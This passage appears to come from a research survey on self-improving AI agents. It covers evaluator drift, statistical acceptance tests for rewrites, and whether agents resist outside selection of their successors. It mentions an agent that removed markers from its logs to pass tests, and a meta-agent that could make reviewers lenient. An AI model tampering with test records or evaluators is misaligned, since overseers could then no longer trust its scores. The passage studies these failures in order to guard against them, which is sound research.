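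For proofs, the evolving search did no better than the baseline at the lower of two search costs, and its best result came later. Without the grader that the search had developed, its best agent averaged 4.03, above the 3.60 of the baseline, which used a fixed evaluator, but below the 4.08 of a system designed by hand.

The check on evaluators can also become less independent. Iacob and colleagues found that the baseline's reviewer accepted machine-written papers more readily than human ones, so they collected machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its possible successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of machine-written papers and 32% of human ones, but its accuracy on unseen human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. With this reward, promotion no longer depends on the anchor alone, and a new evaluator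 can be less accurate by the original standard. The reward also assumes that the machine-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody had checked independently.

### Acceptance tests with statistical guarantees

A measured score can rise by luck, and this becomes more likely as a system considers more rewrites. If each useless rewrite independently has a 5% chance of passing a test, an average of four out of 80 will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is about 98%.

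Iacob and colleagues give two bounds that apply to choosing evaluators. The first is the earlier 2ε bound, with ε now the largest error in a measured accuracy. The second covers a series of *L* selections. If each selected candidate has at most a 5% chance of being worse than its cautious estimate, the chance that at least one of them is worse is at most 5% times *L*. For 11 selections, this guarantees only a 45% chance that all the estimates hold. The 5% is also hard to justify, because picking the highest of many estimates favours candidates whose results were lucky.

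A designer can control the total risk by making the test stricter over time. If the *k*th rewrite may pass by mistake with probability at most

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

then the chance of ever accepting a bad rewrite is at most 5%, however many the system considers. The first rewrite gets an allowance of 2.5% and the tenth only 0.045%.

When tasks are run one at a time, a tester who can stop whenever the results look good will also eventually see a lucky streak. An anytime-valid test allows stopping at any point. One can be built by giving the parent and child the same tasks and counting only those that exactly one of them solves. If the child is no better than the parent, the probability that it is the one that solves each of these tasks is at most 1/2.

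The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the child wins, and halves it whenever the parent wins. If the child is no better, the stake cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, as are ten wins and one loss. Small improvements take much longer to confirm. For a child that wins 60% of these tasks, factors of 1.2 and 0.8 work better, but the stake still typically takes about 150 such tasks to reach 20.

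To combine the two methods, the tester raises the target for each new rewrite. With an allowance of 0.045%, the tenth rewrite has to reach a stake of 2,200. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence, under these conditions:

- The tasks are independent samples from the kind of work that matters, and neither the rewrite nor its author has seen them.
- The agents cannot affect how the test records their results.
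- The score measures what the designers want.

The agent that removed the markers from its logs would pass such a test because it violated the second condition. The guarantee also covers only the child's immediate score, so the test, like the two-gate rule, could reject a weak child whose descendants would have been excellent or accept a strong one whose descendants would not improve.

This kind of test is not complete, in the earlier sense, because it may never accept a real improvement that is too small to detect with the available tasks.

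### Agents without a utility function

The formal models measure how much utility an agent loses when an outside evaluator chooses its successor. One cannot calculate this loss for a Darwin agent, because its program contains no function that assigns values to successors. The agent writes a change that another model has proposed, and the search procedure determines what happens to the result. The underlying language model may have tendencies that affect which changes it makes, but these do not provide a known ranking of successors to compare with the benchmark's ranking.

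The agents are closer to Orseau and Ring's embedded programs, which their designers select by a standard that the programs need not represent. Full scope clearly fails because the agents never compare the search procedure with alternatives. Zhang and colleagues kept that procedure fixed because letting the system improve it could have required far more computation.

One could instead treat the search and its archive as a single agent whose utility function is the final benchmark score. The Darwin and Huxley systems then share a criterion but use different forecasts of which lines will do well. Comparing them gives evidence about the value of better forecasts under one criterion, but little evidence about what happens when two criteria conflict.

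The Red Queen system comes closer to such a conflict, because its meta-agent edits both the agents and the evaluators that may later judge them. A meta-agent that valued future acceptance of its papers would have a reason to make reviewers as lenient as possible without failing on the anchor. But the system does not give the meta-agent this objective. It instructs the meta-agent to improve the code and never shows it the validation results that decide which versions survive.

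A more direct experiment would give an agent an explicit objective and record how it ranks several possible successors. An outside evaluator would then choose among them, using the agent's objective in some runs and a different one in others. If the agent interfered with the evaluator more often when the objectives differed, that would give the formal account of resistance some experimental support. If it interfered equally often either way, the cause would more likely be the search for high scores or ordinary programming errors.
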